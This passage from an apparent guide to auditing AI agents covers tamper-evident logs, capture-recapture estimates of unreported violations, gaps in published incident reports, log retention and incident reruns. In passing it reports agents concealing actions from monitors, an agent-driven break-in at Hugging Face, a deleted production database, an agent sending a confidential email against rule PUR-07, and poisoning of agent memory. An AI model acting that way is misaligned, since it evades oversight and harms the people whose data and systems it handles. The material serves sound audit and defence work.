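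The more often the company sends out the final hash, the less time anyone has to rewrite an entry without detection. If it sends the hash on the hour, somebody could rewrite the 14:02 entry at any time before 15:00.

Even with a perfect outside copy, a hash chain cannot show that the log is complete. If the software had never recorded the email, the entries for 14:00 and 14:05 would be numbers 1 and 2, and every hash would match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a partial remedy by numbering entries separately for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. A dropped entry then leaves a gap in the numbers, but only if the channel has a recorder.

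A hash chain doesn't show that the entries are true either. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit trails, assumes that entries are recorded honestly to begin with. If the agent had been able to write "sent to an approved supplier" into the log at 14:02, the chain would have preserved that false entry unchanged. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a stored hash also doesn't automatically prove who wrote an entry or whether anyone had authorised the action.

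### Estimating the violations nobody reported

An auditor who has checked every report still doesn't know how many violations went unreported. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, *capture and recapture*, also works with two lists of violations.

Suppose a company's agents reported 40 violations in a quarter and a monitor found 50, with 25 on both lists. The monitor found 25 of the 40 that the agents reported, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all violations, its 50 findings imply a total of 80:

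40 × 50 ÷ 25 = 80

The company knows of 65 different violations (40 + 50 − 25), so about 15 remain unseen. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 67 to 92 for the total, so about 2 to 27 violations could be unseen, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that appearing on one list doesn't change a violation's chance of appearing on the other. This fails if the monitor's alert prompts the agent to report. The lists then overlap too much, and the estimate is too low. The auditor should therefore count only self-reports the agent filed before receiving any alert. False alarms also distort the estimate, so somebody has to confirm every finding before it is counted.

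The worst failure occurs when the agents and the monitor miss the same cases. Suppose that some violations are obvious, such as an email to an unlisted address, and others are subtle, such as a confidential term in an otherwise permitted message:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violations | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Agents reported | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Monitor found | 40 | 10 | 50 |
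| On both lists | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| On neither list | 4 | 81 | 85 |

The company sees the same 40, 50 and 25 as before and still estimates that 15 violations are unseen, but the true number is 85.

Estimating each type separately would give the right answer here (30 × 40 ÷ 24 = 50, and 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100). But the estimate for subtle violations is fragile because it depends on a single shared case. If the lists had shared two, the estimate would have been 50. And if neither the agents nor the monitor can detect some type of violation, there could be 500 violations of that type without any change in the three counts.

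Concealment has a similar effect, because an agent that hides an action from the monitor is unlikely to report it voluntarily. For these reasons, an auditor should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. But the estimate can be too high if the two lists cover different kinds of violation and so rarely overlap.

The auditor could check the estimate of 80 in two ways. The first is to compare it with the experiments described earlier. If 80 were right, the agents would have reported half of their violations, which is higher than the overall disclosure rates in those experiments and suggests that 80 is too low. The second is to have people read a random sample of runs that nobody had flagged. If the company had 10,000 runs and 85 unseen violations, a sample of 300 would contain two or three on average. Finding none would be mildly reassuring but still compatible with about 100 unseen violations.

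### What published reports leave out

Outside auditors often have only what the company publishes. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) covers 22 incident reports and 102 agent evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. The incidents include the break-in at Hugging Face and the deletion of a production database.

| Question | Answer missing from |
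|---|---|
| Could the agent have finished its task within its limits? | 9 of 22 incident reports |
| Did the agent stop or ask for help? | 5 of 22 incident reports |
| Did the agent have a way to stop? | 21 of 22 incident reports |
| How often did agents stop safely? | 58 of 102 evaluations |
| Which forbidden attempts did a control block? | 79 of 102 evaluations |
| Which runs failed and which ran out of steps or time? | 79 of 102 evaluations |

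Only one incident report covers the agent's means of stopping. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration mistake prevented the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Without this detail, a reader would conclude that the agent had carried on without trying to stop.

Whether the task was possible can matter even more. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Bouke calculates that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. This gives an investigator a strong lead, though it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the misconduct. Nobody could have calculated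 the figure if OpenAI had not published which tasks were unsolved.

Blocked attempts matter because the chance of a completed violation at each step is the chance that the agent attempts one multiplied by the chance that the controls let it through. Suppose one company's agent attempts a violation in 10% of steps and the controls stop nine in ten. Another company's agent attempts one in 1% of steps, but nothing stops it. Both agents complete violations in 1% of steps. An auditor who sees only completed violations can't tell that the first company needs a better agent and the second needs better controls.

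The controls were usually weak in the published incidents, and 19 of the 22 involved unintended open access to the internet. But none of the reports records how many attempts were blocked before one succeeded, so an auditor can't tell from them how persistent the agents were.

None of the 102 evaluations recorded everything needed for a full estimate of these probabilities, and only 20 published complete step-by-step records. Some of the counts are rough. When a second person reread the incident reports, the two readers agreed only 55% of the time on whether the task had been possible, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". Bouke also chose the questions to fit his statistical model, although most of them would interest any auditor.

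The 26-line example report on the 14:02 email does fairly well against Bouke's proposed minimum list. It includes the number of agents and the times of the violation and its detection. But it doesn't record whether the agent could have got the quotes from approved suppliers, or whether it could have stopped and asked the buyer. It should have a field for each question. If no approved supplier sold cartons any more, the buyer had given the agent a task that it could finish only by breaking PUR-07.

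### How long to keep the evidence

Even a well-designed report loses much of its value once the company deletes the logs it points to. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, a 2026 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires US federal agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. The memorandum isn't entirely consistent, since its scale rates a system "Advanced" on data retention if logs are searchable for only three months. It replaced rules from 2021 because keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved impractical for most agencies.

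These rules don't bind the purchasing agent's operator, but they are a useful benchmark. They would keep the logs of the 14:02 email searchable until March 2027 and retrievable until September 2027. Investigators who started in October 2027 might find only the report.

The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. For example, an attacker could plant false facts about a supplier in an agent's memory over several months, and the earliest log entries might be gone before anyone noticed. If an operator keeps logs for only six months, a yearly auditor would also have none for the first half of the period under review.

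A company could keep all logs for a year and keep the logs behind each incident report for as long as it keeps the report. It should also preserve a random sample of ordinary runs, because if it kept only the logs of reported violations, it would delete the evidence of unreported ones.

Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with privacy when they contain personal data such as the 212 customer names. As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions they recorded. An auditor could still verify the chain and confirm that the system had allowed a certain tool call, but could no longer read the content.

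### Why a rerun may not reproduce the violation

An auditor who has the logs may want to rerun the task to see whether the agent sends the email again, but an identical rerun is often impossible. A model's outputs vary randomly, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the version the agent used. The supplier may also have edited its website, or the buyer may have deleted a message.

If the company saved the model's full input, the auditor can partly solve the problem by giving the same model everything that was in its context at 14:01, replacing the mail tool with a harmless copy, and letting it continue from there. Swish Data's *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, a vendor's summary, lists user prompts, system prompts, model outputs and agents' decisions among the things CISA wants agencies to log.

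Even a series of reruns can miss a rare violation. If the agent had a 5% chance of sending the email under those conditions, 20 reruns would pass without a violation about 36% of the time. Comparing reruns with different wordings of the rule is more informative. Suppose the agent sends the email in 6 of 20 reruns with the shortened rule and in none of 20 with the full rule. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the auditor would have good evidence that the shortened rule contributed to the violation.

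Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish reproducing an incident from collecting forensic evidence of it. The reruns could help explain the 14:02 email, but the auditor doesn't need them to establish that the agent sent it. The mail server's entry would be evidence of that even if the agent never sent such an email again.
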